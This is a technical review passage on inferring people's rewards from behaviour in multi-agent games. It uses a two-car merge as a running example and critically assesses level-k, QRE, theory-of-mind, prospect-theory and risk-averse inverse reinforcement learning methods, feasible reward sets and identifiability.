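1. Start with initial weights for everyone.
2. Compute each person's policy at each level, working up from level 0. Also compute the gradient of each policy, meaning how it would change if the weights changed slightly.
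3. For each recorded interaction, use Bayes' rule to find the probability that each person is at each level, given the current weights.
4. Compute the log-probability of the recorded actions at each level, and average these using the probabilities from step 3.
5. Change the weights in the direction that raises this average, and repeat from step 2 until they settle.

Step 2 needs an approximation because the maximum in the value equation has kinks where no gradient exists. Tian and colleagues replace the maximum with (Σ Q^κ)^(1/κ), which approaches it as κ grows. For two actions worth 3 and 4, the approximation gives 5 when κ = 2 and 4.02 when κ = 10.

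In step 3, the observer starts with equal probabilities for the levels and updates them after every action. Suppose that, with the current weights, a level-1 driver would go with probability 0.8 and a level-2 driver with probability 0.3. If the driver goes once, the probability of level 1 becomes 0.8/(0.8 + 0.3), or about 0.73. If the driver goes again, it becomes 0.64/(0.64 + 0.09), or about 0.88. If the driver then yields, it falls to about 0.67.

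The average in step 4 only approximates the log-likelihood of the record, as Tian and colleagues acknowledge. After a single "go", the average is 0.73·ln 0.8 + 0.27·ln 0.3, or about −0.49. The true log-likelihood is the logarithm of the average probability, ln 0.55, or about −0.60.

The levels inferred in step 3 depend on the current weights, and the weights chosen in step 5 depend on those levels. Poor initial weights could lead to the wrong levels, which could then lead to the wrong weights. The search finds only a local optimum, so Tian and colleagues repeated it from random starting points when they analysed real drivers.

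### From Pac-Man to a real merge

The first tests used simulated agents in two environments. One is a version of Pac-Man in which an agent collects dots in a maze while a ghost tries to stop it. In the other, a car has to merge into a lane that another car occupies. Tian and colleagues set the rewards by hand and generated 30 interactions in each environment from quantal level-k agents at various levels. The algorithm explained the behaviour almost as well as the true model did, and the inferred weights correlated strongly with the true ones. Two baselines did worse, but Tian and colleagues call this comparison mainly a sanity check because the agents followed the model that the algorithm assumes.

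They then used recordings of real drivers at a forced merge, with 30 interactions for training and 15 for testing. Each driver's reward had three features: progress (speed and movement towards the target lane), comfort (acceleration), and safety (distance from other cars).

The baselines also extend maximum-entropy IRL, but they fix in advance how the drivers reason. PR2-MaxEnt assumes that every driver reasons exactly one step deep. LF-MaxEnt makes one driver the leader and the other the follower, and infers each driver's reward separately, as if that driver already knew the path the other would take.

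Nobody knows the true rewards of real drivers, so Tian and colleagues tested each method by using its inferred rewards and its model of interaction to regenerate the test interactions. They measured the average distance between the regenerated and real trajectories, and how often each method correctly predicted whether a driver would yield.

| Method | Trajectory error | Yield decisions correct |
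|---|---|---|
| Inferred levels | 10.86 | 93% |
| PR2-MaxEnt | 17.38 | 73% |
| LF-MaxEnt | 24.02 | 60% |

In one test interaction, both drivers sped up. The merging driver then slowed slightly, saw the other driver slow down too, and sped up again to merge. The method with inferred levels reproduced this exchange. With PR2-MaxEnt, both drivers hesitated until the end of the lane forced the merging driver to act. With LF-MaxEnt, the merging driver gave way.

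The lead is large, but it comes from a small test. The percentages correspond to 14, 11 and 9 out of 15, so if each interaction counts as one decision, the first two methods differ by three interactions. Tian and colleagues reject equilibrium models because people often depart from equilibrium, but they didn't test one on these recordings, so the results don't show whether inferring reasoning levels works better than assuming QRE.

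The extra flexibility also makes the better fit harder to interpret. A method that chooses a level for each driver in each interaction can fit more patterns than one with fixed roles, even if drivers don't reason in levels. Tian and colleagues present this flexibility as the method's advantage and note that the method fitted better from the earliest rounds of training. It had learned little about the rewards by then, so much of the improvement probably came from adjusting the levels. Testing on new interactions guards against simple overfitting, but a closer comparison would also let the leader–follower method infer who leads in each interaction.

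The inferred weights raise a similar doubt. The merging driver's weights balanced progress, comfort and safety, while those of the driver already in the lane emphasised progress and comfort. Tian and colleagues find this plausible, since drivers with right of way tend to leave safety to the others. But those drivers may still care about safety. A driver who is confident that the merging car will give way has no need to brake, however much they want to avoid a crash. The model has no term for right of way, so the inferred weights may partly reflect that confidence rather than how much the driver values safety.

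The baselines gave different weights for the same drivers. PR2-MaxEnt inferred that both drivers cared mostly about safety and comfort. LF-MaxEnt inferred the same for the merging driver, but for the other driver it gave a high weight to either safety or progress, depending on where the search began. The values inferred for these drivers therefore depend heavily on the assumed model of interaction.

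### Where the reasoning starts

Every higher level depends on the rule assumed for level 0, which people may never follow. In the original quantal level-k model, level-0 players choose at random. Sarkar and Czarnecki (2020), in *Solution Concepts in Hierarchical Games under Bounded Rationality*, consider random choice unrealistic for drivers. Tian and colleagues instead have level-0 agents pursue immediate reward and treat other agents as stationary objects.

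At the merge, this choice can matter more than the level. A level-0 B who assumes A is standing still values going at 1 and, with β = 4, goes 98% of the time. If a level-1 A expects this and still goes in 73% of meetings, A's collision cost must be about −0.23, compared with 0.5 under the random rule. The difference would be smaller in a longer game, where a level-0 driver would at least brake for a car directly ahead.

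Deeper reasoning doesn't necessarily remove the effect of the starting rule either, although *A Computable Game-Theoretic Framework for Multi-Agent Theory of Mind* (2025) describes an agent at level infinity as perfectly rational. Suppose each level responds only to the one below, and the collision costs are 0.88 for A and 0.51 for B. If level 0 goes 98% of the time, A goes about 3% of the time at odd levels and about 95% at even levels, however high the level. If level 0 chooses at random, A nearly always yields at high levels.

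One reply is to make level 0 more realistic. Sarkar, Larson and Czarnecki (2021), in *Generalized dynamic cognitive hierarchy models for strategic driving behavior*, question why people would limit themselves to very simple rules while driving. Their level-0 drivers prefer either to wait (accommodating) or to proceed (non-accommodating), and do the opposite if their preferred option isn't safe enough. These drivers react as the situation changes but don't reason about what the other driver wants. A level-1 driver works out which safety thresholds are consistent with the other car's behaviour so far and responds to those.

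Sarkar and colleagues tested this on 1,678 encounters between turning and oncoming vehicles at intersections in Canada and Germany. Averaged over all encounters, their level-1 model matched the observed behaviour in 57% of cases. A quantal level-k model matched 37% with β = 0.5 and 26% with β = 1.

The two models were judged by different criteria, so the comparison is less decisive than it looks. The new model counted as matching a driver if any of five safety thresholds could produce the driver's behaviour, whereas the quantal model had to give that behaviour a probability of at least 0.5. The accommodating style alone matched about 85% of encounters, and the two level-0 styles together matched all of them. Sarkar and colleagues take this as evidence that the styles suit human driving, but a mismatch is unlikely when the style can be chosen after the behaviour is observed.

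They also criticise the rationality coefficient as a possible "catch-all". A low β may mean a driver is indifferent, has conflicting aims, or reasons in a way the model leaves out. Adding levels doesn't remove this problem, since a wrong level-0 rule can also show up as noise.

### Do drivers reason in levels at all?

Sarkar and Czarnecki had earlier compared 25 models using drone footage of 3,649 vehicles and 264 pedestrians at a busy intersection in Waterloo, Canada. They set the reward weights by hand and asked which model best explained drivers' choice of manoeuvres, such as waiting for an oncoming car. Some models used only level-0 drivers, who assumed either the best or the worst of what others could do. At the merge, an optimistic driver would go and a pessimistic one would yield. Other models mixed level-0 and level-1 drivers, with about half at each level.

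A noisy form of Nash equilibrium fitted better than both. In this model, drivers make mistakes but respond as if the others will play their equilibrium strategies exactly. In QRE, people also allow for one another's mistakes.

The result is evidence against the simplest level-k models, but the noisy Nash model had an advantage because Sarkar and Czarnecki measured each driver's error against whichever equilibrium made it smallest. In a game like the merge, going belongs to one equilibrium and yielding to another, so neither choice would count as a mistake. The comparison also stopped at level 1, so it doesn't show how well a model of drivers who reason two steps deep would do.

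### People who change level

Tian and colleagues assume that each person reasons at the same level throughout an interaction. They acknowledge that this may be wrong, since their recordings suggest that drivers sometimes begin by briefly trying to out-think each other.

With the probabilities from the earlier example, ten "go" decisions in a row make level 1 about 18,000 times as likely as level 2. If the driver then changes to level 2 and starts yielding, the observer needs eight yields in a row before level 2 looks more likely. Allowing a 5% chance of a change between steps would reduce this to two. But the observer could then also explain any behaviour that doesn't fit as a change of level, so less of the behaviour would have to be explained by the reward.

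Tian and colleagues suggest including such changes in future work. Sarkar and colleagues describe a related change in level-1 drivers, who revise their beliefs about the other driver during the encounter while their own depth of reasoning stays the same.

### When people don't know what the others want

Level-k reasoning, as Tian and colleagues use it, limits how deeply people reason about one another but assumes that everyone knows everyone else's reward. If A reasons at level 2, for example, A knows exactly how much B minds a collision. This is implausible for strangers, who have to work out one another's aims as they interact.

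*Multiagent Inverse Reinforcement Learning via Theory of Mind Reasoning* (Wu, Sequeira and Pynadath, 2023) addresses this problem for teams. The method starts from a set of "profiles", which are reward functions a teammate might plausibly have, and works in two phases.

1. For each person, go through the record and update the probability of each profile after every action by Bayes' rule. This estimates what the person's teammates could have believed about them at each moment.
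2. Infer each person's own reward with single-agent maximum-entropy IRL, simulating the teammates according to those changing beliefs.

Wu and colleagues tested the method on a simulated search-and-rescue task in which a medic and an explorer look for victims on a grid. The medic can treat victims and call for help, but evacuating a victim requires both agents to be in the same place at the same time. They recorded 16 runs of 25 steps each from agents that knew each other's rewards, then varied which profiles the method could choose from. The table compares the true weights with those the method recovered when it always used the teammate's true reward, and when it had to infer the teammate's profile from each of two sets.

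| Feature | True weight | True reward given | True, opposite or random profile | Random, task-focused or social profile |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medic: evacuate | 0.63 | 0.25 | 0.26 | 0.28 |
| Medic: treat victims | 0.19 | 0.23 | 0.27 | 0.29 |
| Medic: search | 0.06 | 0.18 | 0.16 | 0.16 |
| Medic: wait | 0.03 | 0.27 | 0.23 | 0.26 |
| Explorer: evacuate | 0.50 | 0.76 | 0.17 | 0.30 |
| Explorer: search | 0.25 | 0.23 | 0.21 | 0.43 |
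| Explorer: go to a teammate who calls | 0.25 | 0.01 | 0.62 | 0.26 |

Wu and colleagues emphasise that agents pursuing the recovered rewards behaved much like the originals, even when the original agents began without knowing each other's rewards. But the recovered weights are a poor account of what the agents wanted. The medic hardly valued waiting for its own sake, yet the method gave waiting roughly the same weight as evacuation. The medic probably waited because evacuation takes two agents. Giving the method the teammate's true reward didn't correct this error, so a wrong belief about the teammate can't be the only cause.

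The choice of profiles matters a lot. When the method assumed that each agent believed its teammate wanted the exact opposite of what it wanted, the search never converged. The method still recovered similar behaviour with the final set, which didn't contain the true reward. Wu and colleagues suggest adding each round's inferred rewards to the profiles and repeating until nothing changes. They used only simulated agents, and name human data as the natural next step.

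*Level-2 Inverse Games for Inferring Agents' Estimates of Others' Objectives* (Khan, Li and Fridovich-Keil, 2025) infers what each driver thinks the other wants as an additional set of numbers, without using a list of profiles. "Level 2" refers to these beliefs about others' objectives, not to two steps of level-k reasoning. In the model, each driver solves an imagined game, using their own true objective and their guess at the other's, and then plays their part in its Nash equilibrium. If the guesses are wrong, the two drivers solve different games.

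In a simulated example, two drivers want the same lane, but each is wrong about where the other is heading. They get in each other's way and come to a standstill. An observer who assumes the drivers know each other's aims might conclude that both want to stay where they are. Khan and colleagues' method can instead attribute the standstill to a misunderstanding.

During the standstill, the method at first wrongly estimated that each driver thought the other was aiming for the middle of the road. Once one car began to change lanes, the method recovered that driver's mistaken belief almost exactly. It recovered only the general direction of the other driver's belief, because that belief no longer affected the driver's actions after the cars had separated. Khan and colleagues prove that the inference can have several local solutions even in games with simple dynamics and quadratic costs, so a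 search can stop at the wrong one. At the merge, their approach would add two unknowns, A's guess at B's collision cost and B's guess at A's. The observer would then have to infer four unknowns from two frequencies, even if β is known.

*A Computable Game-Theoretic Framework for Multi-Agent Theory of Mind* combines the two kinds of limitation, with agents that reason in levels and don't know one another's rewards. *Towards Machine Theory of Mind with Large Language Model-Augmented Inverse Planning* (2025) cites Wu and colleagues and uses language models in the inference. A language model could plausibly help where their method is weakest, by suggesting profiles the designer hadn't thought of. To test those suggestions against the record, the observer would still need a model of how people with each profile act.

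### Working out who is on whose side

Levels of reasoning can't explain all social behaviour. If someone helps another person at a cost to themselves, a model in which everyone pursues their own reward can only treat the help as a mistake, however many levels it has. In *Theory of Minds*, Shum, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues (2019) therefore infer which people are working together. They build possible explanations from two kinds of planning. In best-response planning, a person pursues their own reward and treats the others' policies as fixed. In joint planning, a team chooses its members' actions together to maximise the sum of their rewards. Combining the two can describe situations such as A responding to an alliance between B and C. The observer then uses Bayes' rule and the logit rule to find which explanations best fit the observed moves.

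Shum and colleagues tested the program on a hunting game played on a grid with three hunters, two stags and two hares. A hunter can catch a hare alone for 1 point, but catching a stag takes at least two hunters, who share 20 points. The researchers showed nine short scenes to 37 people, who rated at three moments in each scene how likely each pair of hunters was to be cooperating. The program's ratings closely followed theirs, including when a hunter seemed to join a stag hunt and then went for a hare. In one scene, people's ratings of cooperation rose sooner than the program's, and starting the program with a higher probability of cooperation brought its ratings closer to theirs.

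In a second experiment, people predicted each hunter's next move. The program's predictions correlated with theirs at more than 0.7, and it did better than a level-k model without joint planning. But both experiments, like that of Evans and colleagues, measured only agreement with human observers. The game also makes it hard to separate loyalty from self-interest, because half a stag is worth ten hares, and even a purely selfish hunter would go after the stag if they expected someone else to join them.

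All these methods become harder to use in larger groups, for different reasons. For Tian and colleagues, the size of the shared environment is a bigger problem than the number of combinations of reasoning levels. Ten people with three possible levels each have 59,049 combinations, but the objective splits into a separate sum for each person, which leaves 30 terms. The two-car merge already has 250,000 states, and a third car that stays in its lane, with 50 possible positions and five speeds, would raise that to 62.5 million. Tian and colleagues propose using deep reinforcement learning instead of a grid. Wu and colleagues can infer each person's reward in parallel, but each inference still has to simulate the rest of the team.

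In Shum and colleagues' method, the number of ways to divide people into teams also grows rapidly as people are added. Three people can be divided in five ways, counting a person who acts alone as a team of one, and ten people in 115,975 ways. Shum and colleagues suggest narrowing the possibilities with the cues that people themselves use, such as style of dress or language. They warn that this could introduce bias, since an observer may then see an alliance between people who merely look alike.

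## How are attitudes to risk and other systematic biases handled?

In the models so far, people may misjudge what others will do, reason only a step or two ahead, or make mistakes when they choose. But the modeled people all judge their options by average reward, and real people often don't. Many people dislike losing something more than they enjoy gaining the same thing, which consistently biases their choices in one direction.

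Suppose driver A weighs losses 2.25 times as heavily as gains. A otherwise behaves as quantal response equilibrium (QRE) assumes, with a β of 4 and a correct belief that B goes in 40% of meetings. Going is then worth 0.6 − 0.4 × 2.25c to A. Since A goes in 73% of meetings, this value must be about 0.25, so A's collision cost c is about 0.39. An observer who overlooked the extra weight on losses would estimate c as 0.88.

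Calling 0.39 the true cost treats the extra weight as a mistake. If A would still endorse that weight after careful thought, 0.88 better describes what A wants.

Noise can't fully account for A's caution. If the observer keeps the cost at 0.39, lowering β to about 2.2 reproduces the 73%. But if A also meets drivers who go 60% of the time, the extra weight on losses makes A go in only about 38% of those meetings. Without that weight, going is worth 0.17 and yielding 0. The logit rule always makes the better option more likely, so no β can bring A's rate below 50%.

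### Gains, losses and distorted chances

The standard model of such leanings is cumulative prospect theory, which the psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman published in 1992. It changes the calculation of expected reward in two ways. First, it measures outcomes as gains or losses from a reference point. If that point is 0, an outcome x has the value

u(x) = x^α for a gain, and u(x) = −λ(−x)^α for a loss.

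When α is below 1, each further unit matters less than the one before. The number λ is the extra weight on losses, which is 2.25 for A. The theory also allows a different exponent for losses.

Second, people respond to distorted probabilities:

w(p) = p^δ / (p^δ + (1 − p)^δ)^(1/δ).

When δ is 1, nothing changes. When it is 0.5, a 1% chance counts as about 8% and a 90% chance as about 59%.

The theory is "cumulative" because it applies w to the probability of getting an outcome or a better one. The outcome's weight is that value minus w of the probability of getting a strictly better outcome. Suppose a gamble has a 10% chance of a large gain, an 80% chance of a medium one and a 10% chance of a small one. With δ = 0.5, the weights are w(0.1) = 0.198 for the large gain, w(0.9) − w(0.1) = 0.395 for the medium gain and 1 − w(0.9) = 0.407 for the small one. The large and small gains both get much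 more weight than their 10% probabilities. For losses, the theory applies w to the probability of getting an outcome or a worse one.

The theory predicts both of the usual choices in the Allais paradox when α = 0.3 and δ = 0.5, but with α = 0.7 and the same δ, it predicts that people would turn down the certain million.

At the merge, if the observer assumes that A distorts probabilities (δ = 0.5) as well as giving losses extra weight, the inferred cost falls again, from 0.39 to 0.20. The observer can test this assumption against A's record with drivers who go 60% of the time. If A doesn't distort probabilities, that record would imply a cost of 0.51, and the mismatch with 0.20 would reveal the error. The weight on losses, λ, is harder to test because λ and the cost, c, affect A's choice only through their product. To separate them, the observer would need a choice in which the size of the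 loss is known, such as a bet for money, and would have to assume that λ is the same for money and collisions.

### Combining risk with limited reasoning

Tian, Sun and Tomizuka (2020), in *Bounded Risk-Sensitive Markov Games*, put prospect theory inside the quantal level-k model, which the same three researchers later applied to real drivers. Their risk-sensitive version covers two players and sets β to 1. What changes is how a player at each level values a situation. The program takes the probabilities of the other player's actions at the level below, distorts them and rescales them to add up to 1. Calling the results ρ, it then repeats

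V(s) ← max over a of Σ ρ(a′)·u(r(s, a, a′) + γV(s′))

until the values V settle, where a is the player's own action, a′ the other player's and s′ the next state.

The proof that V converges requires every reward to be at least 1, because the slope of x^α never exceeds α above that point. Near zero the curve is very steep, so small errors in V could grow with each pass.

Because the rewards must all be positive and the reference point is 0, nothing counts as a loss, so λ, the loss-aversion parameter, drops out of the model. In the tests, even a collision earns a reward of 1, the lowest available, and the agents treat it as a small gain. Tian and colleagues give loss aversion as one of their reasons for building the model, but the tests don't cover it.

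In the tests, two simulated agents have to leave a room through different doors without colliding. A level-0 agent tends to accommodate the other's next move, so level-1 agents behave aggressively because they expect others to give way. Level-2 agents expect aggression and hold back. Without risk sensitivity, pairs of level-1 agents failed most often and mixed pairs did best. With risk sensitivity (α = 0.7 and δ = 0.5), pairs of level-1 agents succeeded much more often, while the other pairings did worse.

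Both changes follow from the shape of w. A level-1 agent who thinks the other will probably yield underestimates that chance and becomes more careful. A level-2 agent who thinks the other probably won't yield overestimates the small chance that it will, and takes more risks. Because the effect of the bias depends on what a driver expects, an observer who corrected for it by adjusting everyone's collision cost in the same direction would make the estimate worse for one of them.

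The method infers rewards and reasoning levels using the same kind of search as the later study of real drivers, with δ as an additional unknown. It doesn't learn α.

Tian and colleagues also simulated the demonstrators, generating 100 pairs of trajectories from agents that followed the model exactly and had a mixture of levels. The method correctly identified one agent's level in 86% of cases and the other's in 92%. The table shows how closely the inferred rewards matched the true ones.

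| Correlation with true reward | Risk-neutral baseline | Full method |
|---|---|---|
| Rank, first agent | 0.529 | 0.824 |
| Rank, second agent | 0.471 | 0.763 |
| Linear, first agent | 0.615 | 0.865 |
| Linear, second agent | 0.462 | 0.893 |

It's hard to say how much of this gain comes from prospect theory, because the baseline ignores reasoning levels as well as risk attitudes. The leader–follower method LF-MaxEnt also ignores reasoning levels. Running the full method with δ fixed at 1 would have isolated the effect of risk. The later study of real drivers left out prospect theory, so neither paper tests this part of the model on people.

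### Preparing for the worst

A second line of work treats caution as a hedge against other people's behaviour. Zhang and Mazumdar (2025), in *Convergent Q-Learning for Infinite-Horizon General-Sum Markov Games through Behavioral Economics*, study risk-averse quantal response equilibrium, which Mazumdar and others had proposed a year earlier. Each player imagines an adversary who can shift the other players' true policy in the most damaging direction, with a penalty that grows with the size of the shift. The player chooses the policy that does best against this adversary, with the usual bonus for randomness.

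Gonzales and colleagues give a formula for the case where the penalty is the Kullback–Leibler divergence. The player then minimises

(1/τ)·ln E[exp(−τ·payoff)],

less the bonus for randomness, where E averages over the others' actions. The number τ measures risk aversion. Near 0 only the average payoff matters, and when τ is very large only the worst case does.

At the merge, this gives the same formula for the value of going, 1 − q(1 + c), but with a higher q. If τ is 1, A acts as though B goes in 62% of meetings instead of 40%, and the cost that fits A's record falls from 0.88 to 0.22. If τ is 0.5, the cost is 0.42, close to the figure from loss aversion, so two different explanations of A's caution can lead to nearly the same cost. They differ in other situations, though. Risk aversion of this kind always makes A expect worse of B, while distorted probabilities can make A expect either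 better or worse.

Both papers derive behaviour from rewards, but one result would also help an observer who is inferring rewards from behaviour. Zhang and Mazumdar prove that, with enough noise and risk aversion, a one-step game has a single equilibrium whatever its payoffs. The observer would then have only one equilibrium to consider, rather than the three that the merge has under ordinary QRE.

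Their guarantee for long games is much narrower than the paper's title suggests. With two actions per player, the proof requires a discount factor of at most

γ = m / (m + 5.7L),

where m measures how strongly the noise and the penalty pull the players towards one equilibrium, and L how quickly the penalty can change. If m and L are equal, γ can't exceed 0.15, which describes someone who barely looks past the next step. Gonzales and colleagues work with games of fixed length instead. They also separate the risk that comes from other players from the risk that comes from the environment, since other players adapt and the environment doesn't. In their experiments, the risk-averse agents coped better with unfamiliar partners than agents trained to play a Nash equilibrium. This is a result about how well programs play, and doesn't show that people reason in this way.

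To invert the model, the observer would have to estimate τ, β and the reward for each person, and choose a form for the penalty. The observer can't determine three unknowns from one rate at the merge, but could in principle do so from records of A against three groups of drivers, each with a different known rate of going. In longer games, the observer would also need situations that involve chance but no other people, to learn the environmental part of the risk separately.

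### Narrowing the gap to perfect play

Prospect theory and risk aversion each explain why people make errors. The alternative is to specify only how much reward people lose through those errors, whatever the cause.

*Competitive Multi-agent Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Sub-optimal Demonstrations* (Wang and Klabjan, 2018) infers rewards from imperfect play in zero-sum games, such as one between a team of predators and a team of prey. Under any candidate reward, a perfect predator team would score at least the equilibrium value against the recorded prey, and the recorded predators would score at most that value against perfect prey. If these two scores are −17 and −24, the gap between them is 7. The gap is zero when both recorded teams play an equilibrium, and mistakes can only widen it. The method searches for the reward that minimizes the average gap.

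1. Start with a neural network that estimates the reward of each state.
2. Train each team against the strongest opponent that the program can find, which brings both teams close to a Nash equilibrium for the current reward.
3. Every 1,000 rounds, check how much a best-responding opponent could still gain. Go on to step 4 only if the answer is small.
4. Draw a recorded state and let one team take its recorded action, then have the equilibrium policies play the next 50 steps. Do the same for the other team, and adjust the reward to narrow the gap between the two scores.
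5. Return to step 2.

In step 4 the recorded players make only the first move, because the observer doesn't know what they would have done in states they never reached. An extra term in the objective keeps the reward from shrinking to zero everywhere, which would close the gap trivially. The same term favours rewards that fall as the average distance between predators and prey grows.

Wang and Klabjan tested the method with two predators and two prey on a 5-by-5 grid. The predators' true reward depended on how far the more isolated prey was from its nearest predator. The demonstrators were simulated agents that played close to equilibrium, except that each player's move had a 5, 10 or 20% chance of deviating from that play. The shortfall columns show how much worse the learned policies did than equilibrium play, under the true reward and against an equilibrium opponent. The baseline is a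 Bayesian method that assumes the demonstrators are optimal.

| Chance of error | Correlation with true reward | Shortfall, predators | Shortfall, prey | Baseline shortfall, predators | Baseline shortfall, prey |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 0.65 | 11.8% | 4.4% | 24.1% | 33.5% |
| 10% | 0.68 | 10.3% | 6.9% | 44.3% | 33.5% |
| 20% | 0.66 | 13.3% | 9.3% | 68.5% | 33.0% |

The correlation hardly changes as errors become more common, which is impressive. The hint about distance probably doesn't account for most of this result, since the baseline had the same hint and reached a correlation of only 0.28 at the lowest error rate and 0.12 at the highest. However, the baseline was at some disadvantage, because Wang and Klabjan had to rebuild it to handle a game with 390,625 states.

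The demonstrators' errors were random, so they don't test how the method handles systematic bias. If the recorded prey had always preferred to flee left, the method would probably have inferred a reward that makes the left side attractive, because it looks for rewards that make the recorded play look good. The method also can't handle the merge, where both drivers lose from a collision.

### Learning from several imperfect people

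A more cautious approach keeps every reward under which the demonstrator's loss stays within a stated limit, which gives a feasible reward set instead of a single estimate. Two recent papers develop this idea for single-agent problems, using several demonstrators who share the same reward.

*Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Sub-optimal Experts* (Poiani, Curti and colleagues, 2024) assumes that there is one optimal demonstrator and several weaker ones, and that the observer knows a limit on how far each weaker one falls short. In the paper's simplest example, the optimal demonstrator picks one action and a weaker one picks another. The optimal demonstrator's choice shows only that the first action's reward, r₁, is at least as high as the second's, r₂. If the weaker demonstrator loses at most ξ, then r₁ − r₂ ≤ ξ. With rewards between 0 and 1, the first condition alone leaves half of all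 possible reward pairs. Adding the second with ξ = 0.2 leaves 18%.

A slightly worse driver can show how little two options differ in value, which a perfect driver can't. This works only if the worse driver behaves differently from the perfect one and still does nearly as well.

Kim, Deshmukh and colleagues (2026), in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning without an Optimal Demonstrator*, drop the optimal demonstrator. Each person k comes with a declared limit εₖ, and the feasible set contains the rewards that satisfy

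(best achievable reward) − (reward that person k earns) ≤ εₖ

for every k. Each new person can only shrink the set. Kim and colleagues prove that it must shrink if the newcomer spends enough time on actions that nobody else has tried, relative to the newcomer's declared limit. They also show that the set can come close to the one that an optimal demonstrator would have given. One way is for some mixture of the demonstrators to be nearly optimal. The other requires no one to be nearly optimal, as long as for every badly wrong reward there is someone whose record rules it out.

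They compare this with a standard noise-based method that gives each demonstrator their own β. On some datasets the feasible set is almost exactly right, while the noise-based method stays wrong by a fixed amount. According to Kim and colleagues, this happens because likelihood-based methods tend to assign high rewards to whatever people do often, even if it is a common mistake. A method that ranks the demonstrators can fail in the same way. However, the feasible set always includes a reward that is equal everywhere, because such a reward satisfies every limit, so the observer needs a further rule for choosing within the set.

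The same reasoning applies to two records of a single driver. Suppose the observer knows only that A loses at most 0.15 per meeting compared with the best response to how the others actually drive. This limit covers every kind of error, including wrong beliefs about B. Let g be how much more going is worth than yielding. If g is positive, A loses an average of 0.27g per meeting by yielding in 27% of them. If g is negative, A loses an average of 0.73|g| by going in the other 73%. A's record against B then allows any collision cost from 0.11 to 2.01. The record against drivers who go 60% of the time narrows this range to between 0.27 and 1.33.

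### A precise answer or a safe one

The model of loss aversion estimates the disutility of a collision for A at 0.39, which is exactly right if A weighs losses 2.25 times as heavily as gains. If A weighs them equally and the true disutility is 0.88, the model gives the same estimate and still fits the data perfectly. The range from 0.27 to 1.33 contains both values, so it can't be used to distinguish a driver who hardly minds a collision from one who minds it more than twice as much.

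A range is reliable only if the limit used to compute it is correct. The loss-averse A loses about 0.12 per meeting against B. If the observer had set the limit at 0.10, the record against B would have given a range of 0.57 to 1.84, which excludes the true value.

I think the main obstacle to using such limits for human values is that anyone who declares that A loses at most 0.15 must already know a good deal about A's reward. Poiani and colleagues give the example of racing drivers, whose teams employ professionals, test drivers and beginners. Lap times would show roughly how far each falls short. Ordinary driving has no such measure, because it trades speed against safety and consideration for others, and the observer is still trying to find out the right balance.

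Chan and colleagues found that a model of a bias can still help when it gets the bias's strength somewhat wrong. An observer can also check one approach against the other. The model that added distorted probabilities to loss aversion put A's cost at 0.20, outside the range of 0.27 to 1.33, so either that model or the limit must be wrong.

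## When does behaviour determine the reward?

Watching more meetings of the same kind wouldn't narrow the range of 0.27 to 1.33 for driver A's collision cost, because the calculation already took everyone's rates of going as exact. A reward is identifiable if unlimited data would single it out. Otherwise, an observer can at best find the feasible reward set, which contains every reward consistent with the behaviour under a given model of reasoning. The observer needs some model because, by Armstrong and Mindermann's theorem, every reward is feasible without one.

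Even with the right model, behaviour may not determine the reward. Some changes to a reward function cancel out over time and leave behaviour unchanged. A game may have several equilibria, of which people play only one. High stakes can also produce the same behaviour as a tendency to choose consistently.

### Rewards that cancel out

Suppose that A's reward function gives an extra 9 for taking the road to a certain junction and subtracts 10 from whatever A does on arriving there, one step later. If the discount factor γ is 0.9, the later loss counts as 9 when A chooses the road, so the two changes cancel and A drives exactly as before. This is called reward shaping. For any function h that assigns a number to each state, the reward

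r′(s, a) = r(s, a) + γ·Σ P(s′ | s, a)·h(s′) − h(s)

produces the same behaviour as r. In the example, h is 10 at the junction and 0 everywhere else.

An observer who inferred r′ might conclude that A likes heading for the junction and dislikes being there. The error would matter if roadworks later diverted traffic before the junction. Under r′, A could then collect the 9 without losing the 10, so the observer would wrongly predict that A keeps choosing that road.

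In a Markov game, each agent's reward can have its own shaping function. Freihaut and Ramponi (2024), in *On Feasible Rewards in Multi-Agent Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, describe the feasible set when the observed policies are a pure Nash equilibrium, in which everyone takes one definite action in each state. As long as the others keep to the equilibrium, agent i's reward must have the form

rᵢ(s, a) = Vᵢ(s) − γ·Σ P(s′ | s, a)·Vᵢ(s′) − Lᵢ(s, a),

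where a is everyone's joint action. Vᵢ can be any function of the state, which is the freedom that shaping allows. Lᵢ is 0 if agent i takes the equilibrium action and 0 or more if agent i deviates. The equilibrium doesn't restrict what agent i would earn if the others deviated.

### Games with several equilibria

Freihaut and Ramponi use a stag hunt to show that this last gap is serious. Two hunters each choose stag or hare, and an observer sees them both hunt stag every time. The observer learns only that neither hunter would gain by being the only one to switch to hare. The table shows the payoffs for the first and second hunter in the true game and in two other games that fit the same behaviour.

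| Choices | True game | First alternative | Second alternative |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both hunt stag | 3, 3 | 2, 2 | 2, 2 |
| Only the first hunts stag | 0, 0 | 0, 0 | −1, 2 |
| Only the second hunts stag | 0, 0 | 0, 0 | 2, −1 |
| Both hunt hare | 1, 1 | −1, −1 | −10, −10 |

In the true game, hunting hare together is also an equilibrium. In the first alternative it isn't, because stag is better whatever the other hunter does. The second alternative has new equilibria in which one hunts stag and the other hare, much like the equilibria in the merge. Behaviour doesn't fully determine the reward in the merge either. If A always goes and B always yields, the observer learns that B prefers yielding to colliding, but learns nothing about A's collision penalty.

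One remedy is to accept only rewards that preserve every equilibrium of the original game, but the observer would have to know all of them, and even one can be intractable to compute. Freihaut and Ramponi therefore turn to quantal response equilibrium (QRE). Suppose that the first hunter has a β of 0.5 and the second a β of 1. In the true game they hunt stag 78% and 89% of the time. Let x be what a hunter loses by switching to hare when the other hunts stag, and y what a hunter gains by switching to hare when the other hunts hare. If x and y are the same for both hunters, the logit rule gives

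0.89x − 0.11y = ln(0.78/0.22)/0.5 ≈ 2.53,

0.78x − 0.22y = ln(0.89/0.11)/1 ≈ 2.09.

The solution is x ≈ 3 and y ≈ 1, which matches the true game and rules out both alternatives.

They justify moving to QRE by saying it guarantees a unique equilibrium. This is true in zero-sum games but not in general, since the merge can have three QREs. Multiple equilibria are less of a problem under QRE, though, because every action has positive probability in each equilibrium. An observer who sees any one of them therefore gets the same kind of equations.

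The equations had a unique solution because the hunters shared the same x and y. If each hunter had their own x and y, each hunter's record would give one equation with two unknowns. Freihaut and Ramponi prove that behaviour in a QRE constrains only the average reward for each action, weighted by how often the other player takes each of their own actions. In a one-step game where both players have ten actions, each player has 100 unknown payoffs, and that player's choices provide nine equations.

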